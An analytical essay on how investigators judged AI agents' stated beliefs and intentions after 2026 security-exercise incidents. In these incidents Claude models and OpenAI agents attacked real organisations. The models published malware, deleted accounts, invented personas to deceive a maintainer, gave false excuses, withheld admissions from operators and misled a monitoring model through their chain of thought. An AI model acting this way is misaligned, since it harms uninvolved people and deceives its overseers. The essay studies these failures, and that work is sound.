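The evidence for this argument is indirect. Perez and Long expected human feedback to distort self-reports, and gave the example of a romantic chatbot that learns to profess feelings because users like it. They also thought that a model might learn to make false claims about itself if this helped it achieve an objective. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* attributes many forms of deception in models to training that rewards a mixture of correctness, style and safety. In the closest experimental result, models rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning learned to write it and kept cheating. Lindsey's experiments also found that the later stages of training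 strongly affect whether models claim to detect injected thoughts, though the developers had not intended this. A direct test would train two groups of agents on the same tasks, with reviewers who accept stated intentions as an excuse in one group and ignore them in the other. Researchers would then compare how often agents in each group deny having foreseen the harm when they had demonstrably seen a warning.

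The natural remedy is to reward honesty separately from performance. Developers would score the task and the accuracy of the report separately, and admitting to a violation would not lower the task score. An agent that had carelessly deleted the archive would still do badly on the task, but an excuse could not improve that score, and a false one would lower its accuracy score. Perez and Long suggested a more cautious policy for reports of pain and consciousness, which was to detect them automatically and exclude them from training on human feedback. That makes sense where nobody can tell which reports are true, but developers can often check reports about conduct and sometimes those about intentions, and rewarding accuracy in those cases gives a model an incentive to learn to report well.

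Keeping the scores apart may not be enough, because developers who test several versions of an agent and release the one that confesses least are still selecting against confession, even if no confession ever lowered a score. Nor can they ignore what the agent admits, since confessions are meant to help somebody fix the problem. They could use confessions to decide which runs to examine, and then choose between versions by how often they delete files without checking, regardless of what they report afterwards.

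## The Claude intrusions of 2026 and the test of a stated belief

Experiments can show how often models misreport their states, but an investigator usually has only one agent's series of actions and whatever it wrote along the way. Anthropic was in that position in the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. They set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The model did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its partner in running the exercises, knew this.

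Claude Mythos 5 used the connection to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost its target when a machine shut down, searched for it on the internet and broke into an unrelated organisation's systems. The model later recognised a real company and stopped.

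### Anthropic's verdict in July

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, one week after it began searching its records. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and settings around a model. Anthropic reasoned that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. It said the models had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation, "arguably reasonably", since their instructions ruled out internet access. This reasoning makes the evaluation depend on what the models believed, and the evidence for those beliefs is largely what the models wrote about them.

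The company still said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed, and that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real. It also quoted the most troubling passage in the record. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections and because it thought the 2026 date on the systems looked staged.

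Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but the company warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

### The correction in September

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one. The models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing their instructions, and they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. Anthropic still could not say whether the models had realized that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

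Anthropic published its fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on 9 September 2026. The company now said it should not have made such strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It attributed Claude's conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

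Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The *Model Penal Code* uses the word somewhat differently. An agent could have that tendency without being reckless in the code's sense if it never noticed that it might hurt anyone.

The September analysis added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The model had accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to abort the exercise, but the command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. Partly because of these attempts, Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, although it has studied this one in less depth.

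### Four methods, two of which rely on the model's word

Anthropic began by reading each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. The chain of thought shows the reasons the model gave at the time, which may not be all the reasons it had. By April 2026, Anthropic had discovered that it had accidentally trained on chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

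In the second method, the researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. The wording of the question mattered a good deal. For example, "What's going on?" often drew a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

Third, the researchers edited transcripts and ran the model again from the edited point. For example, they might add a sign that a website was real and see whether the model still attacked it. The continuations could not reproduce the original environment perfectly. They also kept the model's earlier actions, so the model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing a pattern.

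The last method was to examine the model's activations with two interpretability tools. The natural language autoencoder turns activations into English descriptions, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

A model's chain of thought and its answers to questions are self-reports, so they are only as reliable as the model's knowledge of its reasons and its honesty about them. Resampling and interpretability do not depend on either. Yet Anthropic trusts the self-reports most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them and because the other two methods are sensitive to how researchers implement them.

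That is a reasonable description of the tools, but experience in reading such statements does not make them true. The July account relied on the most familiar method and went wrong. The September findings are stronger mainly because the researchers compared self-reports with one another. A single answer may be false for many reasons, but if it changes when only one part of the question changes, that part probably affected it. Anthropic likewise has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions. The absolute percentages deserve less trust because other language models did most of the classifying and the researchers could not check all of it by hand.

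Anthropic was also judging its own products. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. Two later METR publications are separate from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a company report from August. The other, published on 5 November, covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's reading of the chain of thought, but outsiders would need access to the model to repeat the rest of the analysis.

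### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet. To find out whether it could recognise them, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the preceding context and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In its chain of thought during the run, the model clearly recognised such signs for about 1 per cent of its actions (three cases), described the results as part of the simulation for 72 per cent, and did not address the question for 27 per cent.

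The comparison is not entirely fair to the model. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original could carry on with its task. The copies also lacked the original's context, which included a good reason for doubt, since the original had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access. A model that had been told this would interpret the same evidence differently from one that had not.

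But such a reason should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to its instructions being right that it is in a simulation, and each finding is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent findings, it should assign a probability of about 56 per cent to being on the real internet (the odds go from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99). These figures are invented, and real findings are not independent, because a replica that can imitate one website can probably imitate others. Still, Mythos 5 carried out almost 1,900 actions, and its answers to questions moved in the opposite direction.

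Just after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its sampled answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model had found nothing to justify this growing confidence. It also never systematically tested whether its environment was real, although its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency, which is an unlikely part of a security exercise.

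The answers depended on more than the evidence, however. Twice during the run, the software replaced the transcript with a summary. The share of answers acknowledging a possible impact fell to almost zero after the first summary and rose to about 40 per cent after the second. The researchers also asked a similar question at the end of resampled runs that began just before the model committed itself, and only 10 per cent of those answers acknowledged a possible impact. Differences in wording and timing may explain the gap between 10 and 88 per cent, but a gap that large makes it risky to treat either figure as a measurement of what the model foresaw.

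### What it admitted, and to whom

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. If the private answers were honest, the model withheld about half of its acknowledgements when it expected operators to see them. It still denied any real harm in 73 per cent of the private answers, so concealment from operators cannot explain most of its denials. The word "private" might also have suggested there was something to confess. The researchers could check this by telling the model that operators would read the answer and would welcome an admission.

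When the model admitted some possibility of harm, often as a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases the model retracted the admission and declared that the environment was certainly a simulation. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and reduced it to 1 or 2 per cent.

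Both of the model's contradictory answers may have been honest, although Anthropic concludes that at least one cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. The belief may have changed between the answers, or the model may have had no definite estimate until someone asked for one, like the model in the game of twenty questions that had no particular object in mind. The exchange does show that the model revised its estimate after a question about its conduct, without receiving new evidence about its target. An honest person can reason like that too, but she should not be trusted to estimate the risk of something she wants to do.

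### Changing the evidence and watching the action

A resampling test can reveal more because it checks whether a stated belief affects conduct. If Mythos 5 was attacking these systems only because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it hold back.

Anthropic edited the results the model saw to make the systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake. It did this at two points, when the model was exploring its connection and just before the model committed to the plan. At the second point, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent when the results showed signs that the systems were real. But the model kept acting outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of cases, whichever evidence it saw. In one continuation, it wrote that the registry looked like the real one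 or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The researchers then added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. After that, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Taken together, these results suggest that the model's belief did affect its conduct, but only at the extreme. It would not knowingly attack a system that it could not describe as simulated, and it would attack one that was probably real as long as a simulation remained possible. Someone who fires into a building because it may be empty has much the same attitude. The search for a simulated registry is also good evidence that Mythos 5 did not aim to harm outsiders. By the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, it wanted the package published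 where the fictional company would install it, and the real victims were a side effect. (The finding may not hold everywhere. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in a separate British test the same model went on even after learning that its target was a real person.)

A less damning explanation is that the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. When the researchers inserted a reminder not to touch any system outside the task, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of cases if the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40 per cent if three of the model's own turns followed it. This tendency may explain why evidence that the situation was real did not change the model's behaviour, without supposing that it had weighed the risk and accepted it. The tendency would still be dangerous, but it is further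 from a decision to ignore other people's interests.

Anthropic also gave other Claude models the same transcript up to the point of commitment, a rough version of the legal test of what a reasonable person would do. Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23 per cent of cases. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back, and most of the others did so more than half the time. Most comparable models would not act on the belief described in July's account as arguably reasonable. The comparison is limited because these models were responding to another model's earlier actions, and for only one turn.

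### Whether the activations contradicted the words

The interpretability results come closest to direct evidence that Mythos 5 doubted what it wrote. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no doubt. The template lens detected representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a control.

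Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. The tools can produce fabricated output, and interpreting the 19 per cent requires knowing how often they produce the same signal when a model has no such doubt. Even an accurate signal could mean only that the model was representing a realistic website. A model can also call a website real without believing that nobody has simulated it.

The descriptions also suggested that the model was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers in which it reported that its actions were harmless. According to one, the model was "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued, so the description may only summarise the text. Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies here, because "building a justification" is a claim about the model's attitude.

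The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but its statements still misled others. A monitoring model repeated the mistake in the July account. When it read the transcript with the chain of thought, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about half.

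### The research model that conceded its bias

The research model considered much more seriously whether the internet it had reached was real. After losing its target, it ran tests, wrote a very long deliberation and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Some evidence did support this, such as implausibly fast replies, but the model's reading was one-sided. It described 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each item alone did so for 66 per cent. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

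When someone later told the model that it had been explaining away signs of reality, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28 per cent it revised its judgement about the environment. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23 per cent of the time on its own transcript. The model's admission does not establish candour, because it is also a self-report and the question was leading. A model that tends to agree with its questioners would have admitted bias whether or not it had been biased. The admission is credible here mainly because the comparison between 31 and 66 per cent supports it.

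Other tests showed that what the model wrote about reality affected what it did. The researchers returned to the point where it had originally recognised a real company, inserted a sentence into its reasoning, and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model always backed off when the sentence stated that the environment was real, and never did when it stated that the environment was a simulation. The researchers wrote these sentences, so the result does not prove that the model's own statements were sincere.

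The same replays made the July case less encouraging. With no inserted sentence, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic notes that a low chance of stopping at any one point might still add up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would stop within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. A company that judged the model by the one run it happened to observe would have judged it too favourably.

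The model's statements about what it would do were no more reliable. Asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 it then carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. But when the researchers gave it a command for ending the task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone, so it was apparently willing to stop when stopping was an available way to finish.

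### Opus 4.7 and the belief in permission

Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company's website and said so. If it was mistaken, it was about whether it had permission. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because its website was reachable from the exercise network and its name matched the target's. When questioned, it said that the company was real in 89 per cent of answers and that it was authorised to access the system in 75 per cent.

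This stated belief did much better in the resampling test. Adding a record that showed a long-established business did not change the model's conduct, as one would expect if the model already thought the company was real. Adding a banner that prohibited unauthorised access reduced the rate at which the model acted against the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining cases involved reading rather than tampering. A forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model behaved as if permission mattered to it and as if it thought it had permission.

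Opus 4.7 had hardly looked into the matter, though. In replays of key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or had authorised the attack only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who specifically had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not. This was another leading question, so the concession is poor evidence of what the model believed during the attack. It is better evidence of what the model could have worked out by asking itself the same question, which is what a charge of negligence requires.

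Another of Opus 4.7's answers is harder to excuse. The researchers asked it to divide its confidence among three explanations of the system. On average it gave 27 per cent to a system built for the exercise, 47 per cent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise. If it held anything like the last estimate while deleting an account, it was taking about a one-in-four risk of attacking an uninvolved company, and believing its report makes the verdict on its actions worse.

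### Three readings of what the models wrote

The models may have mistakenly but sincerely represented the systems as simulated or permitted, and acted on that. They may have persuaded themselves, reaching or keeping a belief because it let them continue. Or they may have been insincere, representing the systems as real and forbidden while writing the opposite. The table uses the penal code's terms by analogy.

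| Model | Sincere mistake | Culpable self-persuasion | Insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Negligent, because it never tested a belief that its own plan made doubtful | Reckless, because it recognised the risk when it chose the plan and then argued the risk away | Reckless, or knowing if it was practically certain of harming outsiders |
| Research model | Closest to an honest error, because it tested the belief and misread the results | Reckless if it noticed that it was discounting the signs of a real system | Knowing, from the point at which it accepted that its target was real |
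| Opus 4.7 | Negligent, because it assumed permission without asking who had given it | Reckless, because it relied on the assumption despite a serious doubt | Knowing, because it attacked a company that it realised had not agreed |

For Mythos 5, the second reading, recklessness, fits best. A sincere mistake does not explain why the model changed what it said but not what it did when it saw clear signs that the setting was real, or why it lowered its estimate of the risk when asked to justify itself. Insincerity would explain both, but the direct evidence for it is thin, and a model that was only pretending would not have needed to look for a simulated registry once it learned the truth. Recklessness is judged by the model's state of mind when it decided to go ahead. It may have had no doubts left by the time it published the package, but that does not excuse it, just as being too drunk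 to notice a pedestrian does not excuse a driver who chose to drink before driving.

The research model falls between the first two readings. It interpreted its tests with a bias, but it did run them, and it would have abandoned the exercise if it could have. Insincerity is the least likely reading for Opus 4.7, because a notice about permission changed its behaviour so much. Whether Opus 4.7 was negligent or reckless depends on whether it had its 25 per cent doubt during the attack or formed it only when asked, and we cannot tell which from its answers.

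Whichever reading is correct, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 each acted wrongly in attacking an uninvolved organisation, and a sincere belief could at most have excused the attack. Even if Keshet is right that language models cannot deserve blame, each reading identifies a different fault to correct. A model that makes honest mistakes needs better information, and one that talks itself into a belief needs training against biased reasoning, which Anthropic has found can help. If a model is insincere, its monitors should not rely on its reasoning.

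People bear some of the responsibility however the incidents are interpreted. Anthropic gave the models false information about their environment, and in the January incident the command for giving up did not work. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. It released the version without them, which its employees found more usable, and now considers omitting the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

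### When "this is a simulation" is usually true

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercise and ran each model through them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that its surroundings were fake in some respect. The record of such a run may look just like that of the real intrusion, with the same statement followed by the same action. Either the belief permits the harmful action or an inclination to act produces the belief, and the runs alone cannot show which.

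Models also have an ordinary reason to think they are in simulations, because during training they usually are. Anthropic found that in only about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was not real, and the website was indeed a mock-up. But a model that has learned to say this whenever it is uncertain will say it on the real internet too, so the statement is a poor guide to the evidence the model had. The problem may be growing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sister model say they suspect they are being tested more often than any other recent Claude model does, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

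One of Anthropic's new rules for outside testers avoids some of this difficulty by having them state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". A model that was told it has no access and then finds an open connection can reasonably wonder whether the statement is true, and an investigator has to work out what it concluded. If the model was instead told not to access the internet, it disobeys by using the connection, whether or not it believed the internet was real.

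## Other investigations of why AI agents acted as they did

The Claude intrusions began with a false statement that the models had no internet access, but in a similar incident in July 2026, the testers had deliberately allowed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, it counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

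In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It then invented several people to press for approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. In August, the institute could not say when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world. It published a longer investigation on 23 October, alongside one by Anthropic. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but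 the two groups had shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

### A false excuse

One of Mythos 5's statements about its own intentions was plainly false. When another GitHub user pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, while replacing the harmful code with a new version of it. The excuse is much the same as in the archive case, but here the agent's next action was enough to show that it was false, so nobody needed to examine its activations or run it again.

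AISI called the deception a by-product of pursuing the task, which may be a fair description of how it arose, since nobody had asked for it. But under the doctrine of double effect, the deception was a means rather than a side effect, because the invented people were useful to the agent only if the maintainer trusted them. On Anscombe's view, the agent intended the deception, even if its only end was to complete the exercise.

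It is less clear whom the agent thought it was deceiving. In its reasoning, it wrote that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that the agent described other people in the same online conversation as real. An agent that believes it is lying to a fictional character does not intend to deceive a real person, so the false excuse cannot show whether the agent foresaw harm to a real person.

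### What the model said when asked, and what it did

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a version of resampling in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They began with a summary of the transcript from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. The summary referred to real people with words such as "persona", which they replaced with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

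The researchers had one copy of the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program invented realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. They asked other copies about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Once the summary had about four additions, the copies of Mythos 5 that were questioned said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the copies that continued the task kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Preparing or attempting a harmful action counted as attacking, as did completing one.

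The answers show that Mythos 5 had enough information to foresee the harm and could put it together when someone asked. They do not show that it was considering the harm when it acted and went ahead anyway, because the copies that gave the answers were not the copies that attacked. In the same way, a woman who has read the weather forecast may go out and leave her windows open without deciding to let the rain in, even though she would have said it was going to rain if someone had asked her at the door.

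The answers are therefore strong evidence that it was negligent. Whether it was reckless depends on what it noticed at the time, and the chain of thought of the copies that attacked is better evidence of that. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In one of them, Mythos 5 recognised a risk when it noticed that a real user was active in a discussion it was about to tamper with. It told itself to be careful, then wrote that the discussion was "presumably staged". In many other attacking runs, the models wrote nothing about possible harm, although they may have noticed the possibility.

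Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. The conclusion that the other three models acted against their better judgement would therefore depend on the wording of one question.

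Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model's answer accurately reflects how it judges such actions when judging them is all it has to do, but not what governs the action itself. They say they would need details of Anthropic's training process to confirm this explanation.

### Absent foresight and ignored foresight

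A warning about harm should stop an agent that causes harm only because it hasn't thought of it, but should make little difference to one that has thought of it and doesn't care. Anthropic's replays of the same incident come close to testing this. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, but in 13 per cent when the researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people.

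The warning prevented about 70 attacks in every 100 replays. In most cases, the model seems to have started an attack because it didn't have the danger to real people in mind, not because it had considered that danger and accepted it. When it attacked despite the warning, it seems more likely to have foreseen the danger and ignored it.

Once the attack was under way, however, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model took its own progress notes as evidence that somebody had already approved the approach, and it discounted later signs of harm. This agrees with AISI's result, because AISI also made its edits late, when the model was about to submit the code.

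The timing may not be the only difference. Most of AISI's additions were facts about the maintainer, whereas Anthropic's warning was about the consequences of the model's own actions. AISI also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 had attacked in every sample with the 16 facts alone, but it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples when the summary also included this section. Momentum alone would not explain this difference, since the attack was equally far advanced in both conditions.

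This raises a doubt about the 13 per cent figure too. A warning in the model's notes gives it information about the world, but it also resembles an instruction to be careful, and the model might obey it without considering the people at risk. The researchers could compare it with a warning about something else, such as the chance that the plan would waste time. If that stopped as many attacks, the effect of the original warning would be little evidence of whether the model had lacked foresight.

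If the warning worked by supplying foresight, Mythos 5 was thoughtless when it began the attack and closer to reckless later. According to Infobae, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the same attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. The thoughtlessness was therefore not a trivial fault, since comparable models usually avoided the attack without needing extraordinary foresight. The original agent also had less excuse than the unwarned copies' behaviour might suggest, because it had already written that GitHub was probably real.

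Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had pursued the assigned task throughout and had no aims of its own. It also called the pressure on the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its internal evaluations. The two judgements are compatible, because an agent can be faithful to its users' goal and still treat other people very badly.

### Bad arguments with a convenient conclusion

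When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answer was often no, with reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. The most common, at 90 per cent, was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants.

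Some of the other arguments were circular. In about a third of answers, the model reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the organisers must have planted the maintainer as the way in. This assumes attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In about a fifth, it pointed out that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. It occasionally argued that independent sources agreed on the date, but if that agreement is evidence at all, it is evidence against a simulation.

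Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, probably to complete the task. They point out that it used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated. In another test, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of the runs with all 16 additions. As it worked, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, without any evidence to justify the change.

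The second point is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so a model that said so could cite good evidence and didn't need bad arguments. Most invalid arguments would therefore probably support the false conclusion even if neither conclusion helped the model with its task. A better test would make the true conclusion the convenient one. For example, the researchers could tell the model that it may approach real developers but must leave simulated ones alone. If the task was shaping its reasoning, the model should then start producing bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

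The growth in the model's confidence is harder to explain without some kind of bias. Momentum might still explain it, if the model treats each further step as a sign that the earlier steps were acceptable. But a person who reasoned like that would also deserve little credit for sincerity. Järviniemi and colleagues, referring to Anthropic's earlier incidents, warn that reading an agent's justification can also make an AI judge more lenient.

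### Reasons for holding back

Investigators usually ask about motives after an agent has done something wrong, but AISI also examined what agents wrote when they refrained. It built 100 simulated security exercises in which an agent could attack someone outside the task, and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried to.

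GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would get the same score if judged only on deliveries, but the reasons they gave for holding back differed. Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5, like Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, mainly cited practical obstacles. If these statements are accurate, removing the obstacles would lead GPT-5.5 to attack more often and would not affect Opus 5.5.

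The models' earlier steps give these statements some support. Every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider, so GPT-5.5 occasionally got further than its record of deliveries suggests. But the classification was rough because many transcripts mixed several reasons.

Another possible explanation for the better behaviour of some Claude models is that they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning whether they would respect limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45 per cent of its answers when AISI asked afterwards. A model that writes "this would harm a third party" may be giving its reason or writing what it expects an examiner to approve of. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment.

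*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied models' reasons for acting through their behaviour rather than their own accounts. It varied 12 features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, and measured how each affected the model's unsanctioned behaviour. If an agent is pursuing an aim, its behaviour should respond to features that help or hinder that aim. This method can show what kinds of consideration influence a model in general, but showing what influenced an agent in a particular incident would require running that incident many times.

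### Motive in the Hugging Face attack

Earlier the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another security evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published their account in August 2026. From the agents' messages and reasoning, they concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded, and less to steal the answers.

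In one respect, the agents' messages are better evidence than Mythos 5's answers to AISI. The agents were writing to one another to get something done, and had less reason to make a good impression on a human reader. Their messages could also guide what other agents did. If one agent asks others to find out how the scorer works and they then look for that information, the request and the conduct support each other as evidence of intent.

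The large number of agents adds limited evidence because agents that read the same board could pick up the same explanation from it, so 700 similar statements might come from a handful of original ones. An agent might also have joined because others had, then repeated their reason even though it played no part in the decision. Statements that agents wrote before they first read the board would be useful because they would be independent.

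The two motives are hard to separate. An agent may want to understand the scorer in order to score higher, and a set of answers might help it do both. The test Ward and colleagues proposed could separate the motives. Investigators would give some agents a full description of the scorer at the start, and give others the answers but no description. If only the description removed the agents' interest in breaking in, that would support METR and Redwood's conclusion. If the answers removed it just as well, the agents were probably after the score. Without such a test, the conclusion is a reasonable reading of a large record, but it should still be qualified with "seemed".

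Neither motive would make the break-in permissible. Hugging Face had not agreed to it, and wanting to understand a scoring rule is hardly a better justification than wanting to cheat. The motive matters more for designing the next evaluation. Clearer instructions might improve the behavior of agents that are confused about the scoring, but agents that want a high score by any means might use those instructions to get one.

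### A doubt that the agent answered for itself

OpenAI described a much smaller case, involving test currency, that shows more about one agent's deliberation. The agent raised an ethical doubt about what it was doing, answered the doubt, and went ahead. When it reported on its work, it did not say where the funds had come from.

The agent's doubt is unusually good evidence of what it noticed. An agent that wants to look innocent has no reason to invent a doubt, and one that never considered the ethics of an action would be unlikely to write about them. So the company could largely rule out the excuse that the problem had never occurred to the agent. The agent's answer to the doubt is less informative. The answer may have persuaded the agent to go ahead, or the agent might have gone ahead whatever answer it came up with. Investigators could remove the answer, leave the doubt in place and rerun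 the agent several times. If it still went ahead every time, the answer probably hadn't persuaded it.

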